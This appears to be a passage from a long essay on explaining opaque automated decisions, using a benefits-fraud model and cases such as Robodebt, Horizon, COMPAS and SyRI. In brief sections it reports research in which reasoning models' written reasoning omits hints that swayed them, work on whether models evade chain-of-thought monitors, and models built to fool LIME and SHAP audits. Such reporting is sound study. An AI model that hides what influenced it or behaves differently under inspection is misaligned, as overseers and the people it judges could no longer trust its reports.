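However, she has to know what to bring to the hearing. If the office tells her it suspects that she lives at the second address on her form, she can bring a letter from the hospital. If it tells her only that her claim looks suspicious, she might bring her bank statements and lose. She needs to know the allegation against her, which is much less than an explanation of the model. Everyone whose payment stops needs to know this. The objection is therefore stronger against a right to have the system explained than against a right to know the allegation.

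Karlan and Kugelberg also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. For example, governments plan flood defences with models that few citizens can follow, and hardly anyone claims a right to have them explained. This is a fair criticism of people who single out algorithms, but Vredenburgh applies her right to any institution that people can't avoid, and Lazar bases his duties on power. Flood defences also differ from a fraud verdict in that they don't accuse anyone.

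### What the benefits office would have to show

The publicity requirement is most convincing when it concerns the choices people made when setting up a system. At the benefits office, somebody decided what the model should predict, which records it could use and how many honest claimants the office would risk cutting off to catch one fraud. Even if nobody can understand the model, these people can state their choices and give their reasons, so its complexity doesn't excuse them from doing so. If they refuse, voters can't judge whether they agree with those choices.

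The office can also publish its error rates, including the rates for different groups of claimants. For systems whose individual decisions nobody can explain, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests other substitutes, such as stable public principles about what the system will and won't do, short letters in plain language, and a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered. These measures are meant to make people accept a system's authority, and research on courts and police finds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they receive an explanation they can understand. A better reason to adopt the measures is that they would also let people find out if a system doesn't deserve to be accepted.

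Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so other considerations can outweigh the requirement. If criminals were emptying thousands of claimants' accounts, the office might be right to freeze suspicious payments for a day based on an unexplained score. Freezing them for months would be harder to defend, because by then the office could have investigated.

How much the office must be able to explain about a single claim depends on how it uses the score. If a score of 0.91 only leads an investigator to look at the claim, the office can later tell the claimant what the investigator found. The verdict then rests on the investigator's reasons, which the claimant can answer even if nobody knows why the model flagged her. If the office stops the payment because of the score alone, it has no allegation for her to answer, even if it publishes its error rates.

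## What can an opaque system show, and do human officials show more?

A caseworker who had stopped the woman's payment could have given a reason, such as the second address on the form. But people don't always know what led them to a decision, so the stated reason might not have been the real one. Some philosophers therefore think it is unfair to reject the fraud model for giving verdicts nobody can explain, when nobody can fully explain a caseworker's decisions either.

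### The double-standard objection

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) directs this objection at people who want to inspect the inner workings of algorithms. A judge who explains a sentence lists the considerations that mattered and perhaps how much weight she gave each. She can't describe what happened in her brain. Appeal courts are also reluctant to reconsider her judgment of whether a witness was honest. Yet in 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, called it unacceptable to use any AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could produce a full explanation of its decisions.

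Zerilli and colleagues want machines to meet the standard that people meet. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that we usually explain what people do by their beliefs and aims. Saying that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her choice better than even a complete catalogue of her brain states would. Similarly, the office could tell a claimant which facts raised her score the most, without describing the model's calculations.

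They support a legal right to explanations, but they think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Their one exception is that it would probably be justified to hold machines to a stricter standard if they became much more accurate and less biased than people.

*Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) argues that algorithms can be easier to examine than people, because their developers have to specify things that human decision-makers usually leave vague. An investigator who suspects that the fraud model treats foreigners harshly can look up what it predicts and which records it learned from. She can also change the nationality on a copy of a claim and run the model again. The same test is unreliable with a caseworker, who may remember the first claim.

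### Do people know their own reasons?

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how well people track their own opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden strip of paper had come off, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now seemed to have wanted to permit it.

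In this experiment, 69 per cent of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had just said. Even when people had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. But some trace of the original opinion may survive. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment in Argentina, in which people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change.

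These experiments show that people can sincerely defend a decision they never made, but not that people are usually wrong about the decisions they did make. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested more directly how well people know what drives their choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films, then reported how much each of nine features had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate about the weights than the participant was, so people seem to have some direct knowledge of how they choose.

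A caseworker may know herself less well than this suggests. People readily admit to liking a large kitchen, but she may not want to admit, even to herself, that a claimant's accent put her off. Some evidence suggests that officials do not decide as the law expects. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami found that a simple rule predicted bail decisions in two courts better than a model based on due process. The judges mostly followed the police, the prosecution and earlier judges, whose decisions were not significantly related to the facts of the case. But *On the complexity of traffic judges decisions* (2008) did not reproduce this result in traffic courts, and neither study shows whether judges would have described their own methods correctly.

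The evidence supports only a weaker version of the objection. A caseworker's reasons are an unreliable guide to why she decided as she did, but they are probably better than nothing. People may still overrate them. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that people object to unexplained algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

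### What an institution can show without reading minds

The usual reply to the double-standard objection is that institutions can justify an official's decision even if she doesn't know what really led her to it. When a caseworker stops a payment, the office can state the rule she applied, produce the evidence and prove that she had the power to decide. An appeal tribunal can then check whether the evidence meets the rule, whatever she privately thought of the claimant.

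This reply doesn't rule out using the fraud model. An office that uses the model can show just as much, as long as it doesn't offer the score in place of the evidence.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives a different reason for treating machines more strictly. Hill accepts that opaque systems may be no more opaque than people, but argues that human opacity is safer because human minds work in similar ways and we have long experience of them. An experienced tribunal knows that tired caseworkers skip documents and that some distrust foreigners. It wouldn't think to check whether a model had learned to penalise forms uploaded from a public library. Hill's concern is how stable, uniform and safe a decision-maker's hidden processes are, so he would be just as strict with a new kind of human whose mind was equally unfamiliar. This is a good reason for extra testing,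 but less clearly a reason to require explanations, since a thorough test might reveal the library problem before anyone could explain it.

Designers can also change a program in a way that nobody can change a brain. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down. To prevent another crash, an engineer would need to know that the system relied on a single sensor, which is a fact about its design. It wouldn't help her to be told, in Dennett's terms, that the system "believed" the nose was too high. When people can fix a design, they have a reason to ask about it that doesn't apply to a judge's brain.

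The benefits office would need a different method to show each of the five things that Lazar thinks people need to know.

| What people need to know | How the office can show it |
|---|---|
| Which rule it applied | Use a model simple enough to read, or at least publish the threshold and what the model predicts |
| Which data it used | Give each claimant her record exactly as the model received it |
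| Whether it treats like cases alike | Let outside auditors compare its decisions about similar claimants |
| Whether a trivial change would reverse a verdict | Run the claim again with small changes |
| Who authorised the system | Publish the legal power, the contract and the name of the official who approved the threshold |

The office can show the data and the authorisation by keeping records. If the woman could see her record, she might find that the office had listed the hospital as her second home. To show the other three things, the office has to choose a suitable model or run tests.

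### Models simple enough to read

The office could replace its model with a points card. Suppose a claim gets 4 points if the income on the form is at least £100 a month below the tax records, 3 points for an unexplained second address, and 1 point for each missed appointment. The office stops the payment at 7 points. A claimant with the income gap and the second address can work out her total and see that a good explanation of either would restore her payment.

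The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models like this for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She thinks such models often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, the points system also did about as well as a more sophisticated model.

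Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, also prefer readable models but warn that they are sometimes less accurate. They invented data on 150 law school applicants, with undergraduate grade averages and entrance test scores. A model that separated good and bad applicants with a straight line made 9 mistakes, and a small neural network, which could use a curve, made 6. At those error rates, the straight-line model would make 2,000 more mistakes a year in an office with 100,000 claims. The example shows only that a trade-off is possible, so the office should compare both kinds of model on a random audit before assuming that a readable one would be less accurate.

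A readable rule can still be unjust, as the points card would be if it penalised foreign surnames. But being able to read the card would help people see what to object to. This advantage shrinks as the card grows, because a claimant couldn't usefully check 3,000 entries.

### Explanations made after the verdict

If the office keeps its opaque model, it can use a second program to explain the first. A popular one called LIME explains one verdict at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of a claim, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

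L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, and L measures how badly g matches it near the claim. The function π determines what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty for making g complicated. Someone has to choose L, π and Ω, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same verdict.

Another popular method, SHAP, divides the score among the facts of the claim. Suppose an ordinary form scores 0.11, a form with only a second address scores 0.31, a form with only an income gap scores 0.21, and a form with both scores 0.91. Adding the address to an ordinary form raises the score by 0.20, and adding it to a form that already has the income gap raises it by 0.70. A simple version of SHAP averages these two increases, so the address's share is 0.45. The income gap's share is the average of 0.10 and 0.60, or 0.35. Together with the ordinary form's 0.11, the two shares add up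 to the full score of 0.91.

But a claimant could easily misread these figures. If she cleared up the income gap, her score would fall to 0.31, because the model reacts mainly to the combination of the two facts. From the figures, she might expect it to fall by only 0.35, to 0.56. The method's averages are accurate, but they don't show what the model would do if she changed one thing.

Babic and Cohen call explanations of this kind fool's gold. In their law school example, a straight line approximates the neural network well for average applicants but badly for someone with an entrance score of 175. It implies that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4. A new line fitted to her case would be more accurate for her, but two rejected applicants could then compare their explanations and find that neither formula accounts for both rejections.

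They compare the method to a court clerk explaining a judge's decisions. A prisoner asks the clerk why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases and notices that everyone the judge released had earned a school certificate in prison. He gives this as the reason, although he has no idea whether the judge cared about it. If everyone released had worn a blue T-shirt, that explanation would have fitted the decisions equally well.

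This criticism goes slightly too far. Two applicants can get different formulas that are both true, just as the steepest way up a hill depends on where you stand. But an applicant can't tell how much her details could change before her formula stops working. LIME has one advantage over the clerk, who only looked at past cases: it can test altered claims on the model. An engineer who knows these limits can use the method to look for faults, but an office that prints the result in a letter as "the reason for our decision" is misleading people.

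The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks justifying a decision matters more than identifying its actual cause. If a bank's algorithm rejects a loan and the applicant's income is too low, the bank can say so, whether or not income drove the result. Babic and Cohen answer her with the example of someone who turns a man down, saying he is under six feet tall, and then starts seeing a shorter man. Height may have been a permissible reason for turning him down, but it wasn't the actual one. Both sides are partly right about the benefits office. An investigator's findings can justify stopping a payment, but the office shouldn't present them as the reason it picked that claimant to investigate.

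A developer can also deliberately make explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial copies that these two explanation methods generate. The explanations then often attributed the models' decisions to harmless facts, so an inspector who relied on them could have approved a racist model.

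### Can a language model write out its reasons?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an office that used one to assess claims could keep this text and show it to claimants. The text is useful as an explanation only if it mentions what affected the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers could be fairly sure that the hint had affected it, and they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning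 that left out the hint was longer on average, so readers could not take a long and careful explanation as evidence of honesty.

The results may be less discouraging for hard tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its steps to finish a long calculation. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this argument and reports that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when they couldn't complete a task without writing out the steps.

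Judging one benefits claim is probably closer to the first kind of task. If a claimant's surname influenced the verdict, the model wouldn't need to write that down, and its reasoning might discuss only her income and address. The office could test for this by changing the surname on many claims and comparing the verdicts. Chen and colleagues used this method with their hints, and it works whether or not the written reasoning is accurate.

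### Counterfactuals

The office could tell a claimant what would have changed the verdict instead of explaining how the model works. It might say, "Had your declared income been £640 a month instead of £590, we would have paid your claim." This is a *counterfactual explanation*. To find one, a program searches for a small change that brings the score below the threshold, preferably in something the claimant can control. The office can do this without examining the model's inner workings or revealing trade secrets. It can also check the result by running the claim again with £640, so a counterfactual is easier to verify than the formulas that LIME produces.

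The explanation may still be useless. If £590 was a typing mistake, the claimant knows what to correct, but if she really earned £590, she can act on the explanation only by lying or earning more. The claim might also have passed without the second address, and telling her that would have prompted her to send a letter from the hospital. An office that gives only one counterfactual decides which of these changes she learns about.

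Zeynep Pamuk (2025), in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, objects that counterfactuals can increase the state's power over people even while helping them get what they want. Her example is a child protection algorithm. If officials told parents that they could keep their child by moving house or getting mental health treatment, most would feel they had to obey. They couldn't judge whether the advice made sense, because they wouldn't know why the algorithm connected these things with danger to the child. Counterfactuals also put the blame on the individual by implying that she, rather than the system, needs to change.

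Pamuk acknowledges that human officials also give people conditions, but parents can argue with a social worker and ask what a condition is for. Pamuk's objection is strongest where an office uses counterfactuals as instructions, and much weaker where a claimant uses one to find a mistake in her record, which lets her challenge the office on its own evidence.

Counterfactuals can also test whether a trivial change would reverse a verdict. Suppose the woman's claim scores 0.91 if she submits it on a Monday and 0.88 if she submits it on a Sunday. If the threshold is 0.9, she loses her income because she submitted it on a Monday. Before stopping a payment, the office could rerun the claim with a few such changes and send any whose verdict changes to an officer.

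### Audits and the experts who do them

Only a comparison of many cases can show whether the office treats like cases alike, so an auditor has to make it, and the result can mislead her. Suppose the office stops payments to 6 per cent of renters and 2 per cent of homeowners, and explains that its model penalises people who move often. If the auditor compares renters and homeowners who have moved equally often, the difference may disappear. But if moving often has nothing to do with fraud, the model is penalising renters for no good reason, and comparing only people who have moved equally often hides this.

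In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a method that avoids this mistake. They look for unjustified differences between people who are similar in the way that matters, such as equally qualified job applicants, rather than asking whether group membership caused a decision. At the benefits office, the auditor would compare renters and homeowners with the same estimated risk of fraud. If the office still stopped three times as many renters' claims, it would have to justify the difference, whether or not anyone intended it. But she would need good risk estimates, which the office can get only by investigating some claims at random.

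Pamuk worries that people then come to depend on experts. Ordinary citizens can't interpret the output of LIME or SHAP. Officials often can't either, so they hire specialists, sometimes from the company that built the system. These specialists decide what counts as bias and which findings to pass on. Pamuk thinks transparency mainly empowers the people who can understand what the government discloses, though she doesn't reject it.

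Her example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county published much of its data and its methods, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study. Experts still disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and the official evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that staff had reduced those disparities by distrusting its recommendations. Families in the county had no obvious way to decide who was right.

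Pamuk wants officials to explain in public why they set up the system, what they chose to predict, how well the system predicts it, and who gains and loses from it. She calls this a *system-level justification*. She points to the formula that the British government used in 2020 to award grades for A-levels, the main school-leaving qualification in England, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Once people learned that the government had designed the formula to limit grade inflation, they could see which choices had caused the harm and who had made them. The protests that followed led to the resignations of the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant.

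This case was unusually easy for the public to judge because the students all got their grades at once and could compare them. Fraud suspects are scattered and often ashamed, so few will discover that the office has treated others the same way. They depend on someone, probably an expert, to collect the cases. Pamuk's proposal therefore needs audits as much as public debate. To reduce the dependence she describes, the office could give several independent groups, including some that claimants choose, access to the model and a sample of its real decisions. Real decisions matter because a model like the ones Slack and colleagues built could pass a test on artificial claims.

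The auditors should examine the caseworkers' decisions too. Jung and colleagues' method also works for human decisions, so the auditors could use it to check whether caseworkers stop more renters' claims than the renters' risk of fraud justifies. If they do, the caseworkers' explanations may not reveal why, and nobody can rerun a caseworker's decision with one fact changed. The auditors could give a group of caseworkers invented claims that differ only in whether the claimant rents, but this would reveal an average tendency, not what happened in any one case. With the model, the auditors could change that fact on the woman's own claim and see whether the office would have paid her.

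## What have courts and lawmakers decided when institutions trusted the system?

Auditors need access to the system to run tests like these. In the best-known court cases, the institution that relied on the system also controlled who could examine it. Australia's benefits agency and Britain's Post Office trusted programs that were wrong. In Houston, Wisconsin and the Netherlands, the main complaint was that the people affected couldn't check the system, whether or not it was right.

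### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money it thought it had overpaid to people on benefits. A program compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the government issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

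The scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a year's income equally over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then stops working and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so averaging makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits. The agency then tells her to repay benefits she was entitled to.

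An expert who advised the later public inquiry explains in The Conversation that averaging assumes people earn the same amount all year, which is unlikely for students and anyone else without regular full-time hours. The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. The agency could compare far more records than its staff could check by hand, but an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money.

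People who received a notice had to disprove it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the agency pursued supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. Some people therefore needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

Many people who appealed won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was still running. But the tribunal didn't publish its lower-level decisions, and the agency generally didn't appeal to the higher level, where the decisions would have become public. Each ruling therefore helped one person, and the agency could keep using the method. This is a weakness in the proposal to give people a new hearing instead of an explanation, because a hearing can correct one verdict without revealing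 that thousands of others contain the same mistake.

In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful. By then the agency had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020 and another $475 million in compensation in 2025.

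The royal commission into Robodebt heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Its report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A sealed chapter recommended referring several people for prosecution (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023).

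### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters are self-employed managers who run many of Britain's post offices, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon could make a branch appear to have less money than it should. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters pay the difference and prosecuted many of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. It secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

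A subpostmaster could see the shortfall on her screen but not the bug that caused it. The Post Office knew that Horizon had faults an operator wouldn't notice, but it didn't disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The faults came to light largely because 555 claimants sued together, which gave their experts access to Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. Courts then began to overturn the convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of those that remained.

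The law of evidence had made the bugs harder to expose. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section because it served "no useful purpose". Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

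Solicitors Journal reports the criticism that this presumption rests on the false belief that operators cause most computer errors or can see them when they happen. Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that the repeal in practice moved the burden of proof to the defendant. He quotes a man who bought a fish supper in Scotland in 2022 and whose bank statement placed him at a café in Devon, 450 miles away. The man knew where he had eaten, and the café could have confirmed it. A subpostmaster accused of stealing money that had never existed needed Fujitsu's error records but had no way to get them.

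Under the presumption, courts believe the system (step 3 of the "trust the system" argument) without any evidence that it is accurate (step 2). The track-record argument for deference at least requires a track record, but the Post Office didn't have to produce one in the Horizon prosecutions.

In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow trials, since much of the evidence in modern cases is digital. It suggested treating text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. It also attributed the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and noted that no change to the presumption would stop someone from misleading a court.

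The last point is true, but the presumption made it easier to hide the bugs. If the Post Office had needed to show that Horizon worked, it would have had to call a witness or produce records, and the defence could have challenged either. Bringing back section 69 isn't the only alternative. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study the use of AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated.

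The Ministry of Justice's consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), has closed, and the government that opened it has since left office. In September 2026 the consultation's page still showed no response. Unless Parliament or the courts change the rule, a defendant still has to produce evidence that the computer went wrong.

The Post Office has been opposing appeals by people convicted while using Capture, software that some branches used before Horizon. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office's chairman argued in May 2026 that it wasn't clear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture, and that other evidence might support the convictions. The board that advises on compensation rejected this argument. The dispute shows why courts should record how much weight they give to a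 computer's output, since otherwise nobody can tell years later whether a conviction depended on it.

### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the company SAS. The model estimated each teacher's effect on test scores by comparing the progress of the teacher's students with that of students across the state. The district used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers whose scores it rated ineffective.

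SAS treated its code as a trade secret. Teachers saw their scores and some general information about the method, but couldn't reproduce the calculation. When their union sued, SAS let the union's expert examine some of the material under restrictions, and he couldn't reproduce the scores either. The district also admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's.

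In May 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers to take their main claim to trial. The US Constitution requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before taking away a job in which someone has a protected interest, and the court held that the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. It rejected their separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate for a rational government to use, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools.

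The court therefore never decided whether EVAAS rated teachers well or said that SAS must publish its code. If a district can't give teachers a fair procedure without revealing a trade secret, it can stop using the formula to dismiss them, and the company can keep the formula secret. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

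The ruling came from a single district court before trial, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But it gives a practical answer to the common argument that governments must accept secrecy to get good software, since a school district can refuse to buy it on those terms.

### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 after a drive-by shooting in which nobody was hurt. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes how the sentencing court ordered a COMPAS assessment, which used Loomis's criminal file and an interview to score his risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The judge ruled out probation, citing the result along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

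Loomis and his lawyer saw the scores but not the secret formula behind them, and Loomis argued that this denied him a fair procedure. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check his answers and the public records the software had used, that the score was only one consideration, and that the judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

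The Wisconsin court set limits on the use of COMPAS scores. Reports that contain them must include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but they may consider them when deciding whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community.

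That distinction is hard to maintain, because a judge who decides that an offender can't live safely in the community will usually send him to prison. The warnings are also of limited use to a judge who doesn't know how large the tool's errors are. And although Loomis could check his answers, that wouldn't have revealed a mistake in the weight the formula gave them.

The different outcomes in Houston and Loomis are easier to defend if the score really did not affect Loomis's sentence. A Houston teacher could lose her job because of her score, whereas Loomis's judge had other reasons that a higher court could review. But the more a court relies on this defence, the less reason it has to use the tool. Chesterman points out that courts can deal with trade secrets by ordering disclosure. Before deciding that secrecy did no harm, the Wisconsin court could have considered whether an expert should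 examine the formula in private.

### SyRI

A Dutch law of 2014 allowed public agencies to combine up to 17 categories of records, including tax, benefits, housing and debt, to look for people who might be committing fraud. The system, called SyRI, produced a list of people for officials to investigate. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods and kept the risk indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The government didn't have to tell people the system had flagged them.

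Civil rights groups and several individuals sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology to fight fraud, but held that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because it wasn't transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion. They couldn't check the government's claim that SyRI used fixed indicators and didn't learn from data, or rule out that the system discriminated against poorer people or migrants. The government didn't appeal.

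Nobody had to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person, so this case comes closest to enforcing the publicity requirement. Still, the court weighed the intrusion into privacy against its benefits, and it might have upheld a law with narrower data sharing and independent checks.

The ruling also makes it harder to argue that a secret score does little harm if officials use it only to decide whom to investigate. A flag from SyRI didn't stop anyone's benefits, but the court found that it still had a significant effect on the person's private life. A benefits investigator who explains her findings to a claimant may also have to justify how the office selected that claimant for investigation.

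### Simple programs and hidden records

These cases had little to do with patterns too complex for people to understand. Robodebt's central step was division, and Horizon was an accounting program whose engineers kept lists of its faults. The Dutch government said SyRI applied indicators that people had chosen. EVAAS and COMPAS used more complex statistics, but their owners could have shown an expert how the systems worked.

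The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* makes the same distinction. It argues that even a technically simple system can be hidden when a government buys it in private from a company that keeps its methods secret. In such cases, people can't defend the secrecy as necessary for accuracy. Disclosing Horizon's bugs would not have made the system work any worse, and showing the calculation in every Robodebt letter would not have made Robodebt less accurate.

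All five cases became famous because someone suffered serious harm or objected strongly enough to sue. Systems rarely end up in court if they work well or if nobody discovers their mistakes, so these cases can't show how often trust in a system is misplaced. Finding that out would take random audits of many systems, including those that nobody has complained about.

The Horizon and Robodebt cases show that an institution's continued confidence in a system is poor evidence that the system works. The Post Office prosecuted people for about 15 years based on Horizon's figures, and Australian officials continued with Robodebt despite warnings from lawyers and repeated defeats at the tribunal. Both institutions were also trying to recover money, which gave them a reason not to look for mistakes.

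### What must an explanation contain under EU law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to simple programs as well as to machine learning. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly agreed to it. A benefits office would probably need a law authorising its automated decisions. In the other two cases, the GDPR itself guarantees people at least the right to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

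Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this included a right to have a particular decision explained. The GDPR mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in its preamble, which isn't binding, and some scholars concluded in 2017 that people were entitled only to a general description of the system.

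The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has settled much of this dispute. It first considered whether organisations could avoid Article 22 by having one calculate a score and another make the formal decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other organisation "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq. A benefits office might therefore come under Article 22 if a vendor produced the score of 0.91 and caseworkers nearly always followed the vendor's scores, although the SCHUFA case concerned private contracts.

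The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain the assessment, but the authority enforcing the order decided that the agency had already said enough.

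The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the woman to understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm or a description of every step isn't enough, because she wouldn't understand them. The agency also can't use the complexity of the process as a reason to refuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

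The Austrian court was also worried that a company could give a false explanation without anyone knowing. Its expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave to each fact about the woman, and a list of other people's scores that she could compare with hers. The list would contain other people's data, and the agency said the formula was a trade secret.

The CJEU ruled that the agency must give any information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the woman may see. EU countries can't decide the matter in advance, so the judgment rules out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The woman may never see the formula herself, but the authority or court can check whether the explanation is true, whereas no court in Wisconsin examined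 COMPAS's formula on Loomis's behalf.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) shares Hadfield's concern with justification and argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal explanation. If a bank tells an applicant only that her age contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection, she still doesn't know whether the bank was legally entitled to reject her.

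### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation (European Commission, *Article 86*, current text). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

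Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because EU consumer credit rules contain their own right to an explanation. Article 86 may mainly be useful for decisions that the GDPR doesn't clearly cover, such as those in which an official considers a score and then decides for herself.

The right in Article 86 is formally in force, because the AI Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026 and the list of exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't include Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying most of these, including systems that decide on public benefits, don't apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed those rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Data Governance for Generative and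 Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats December 2027 as the date from which the right will matter in practice. If a claimant relied on Article 86 in December 2026, the office could reply that its model doesn't yet legally count as high-risk.

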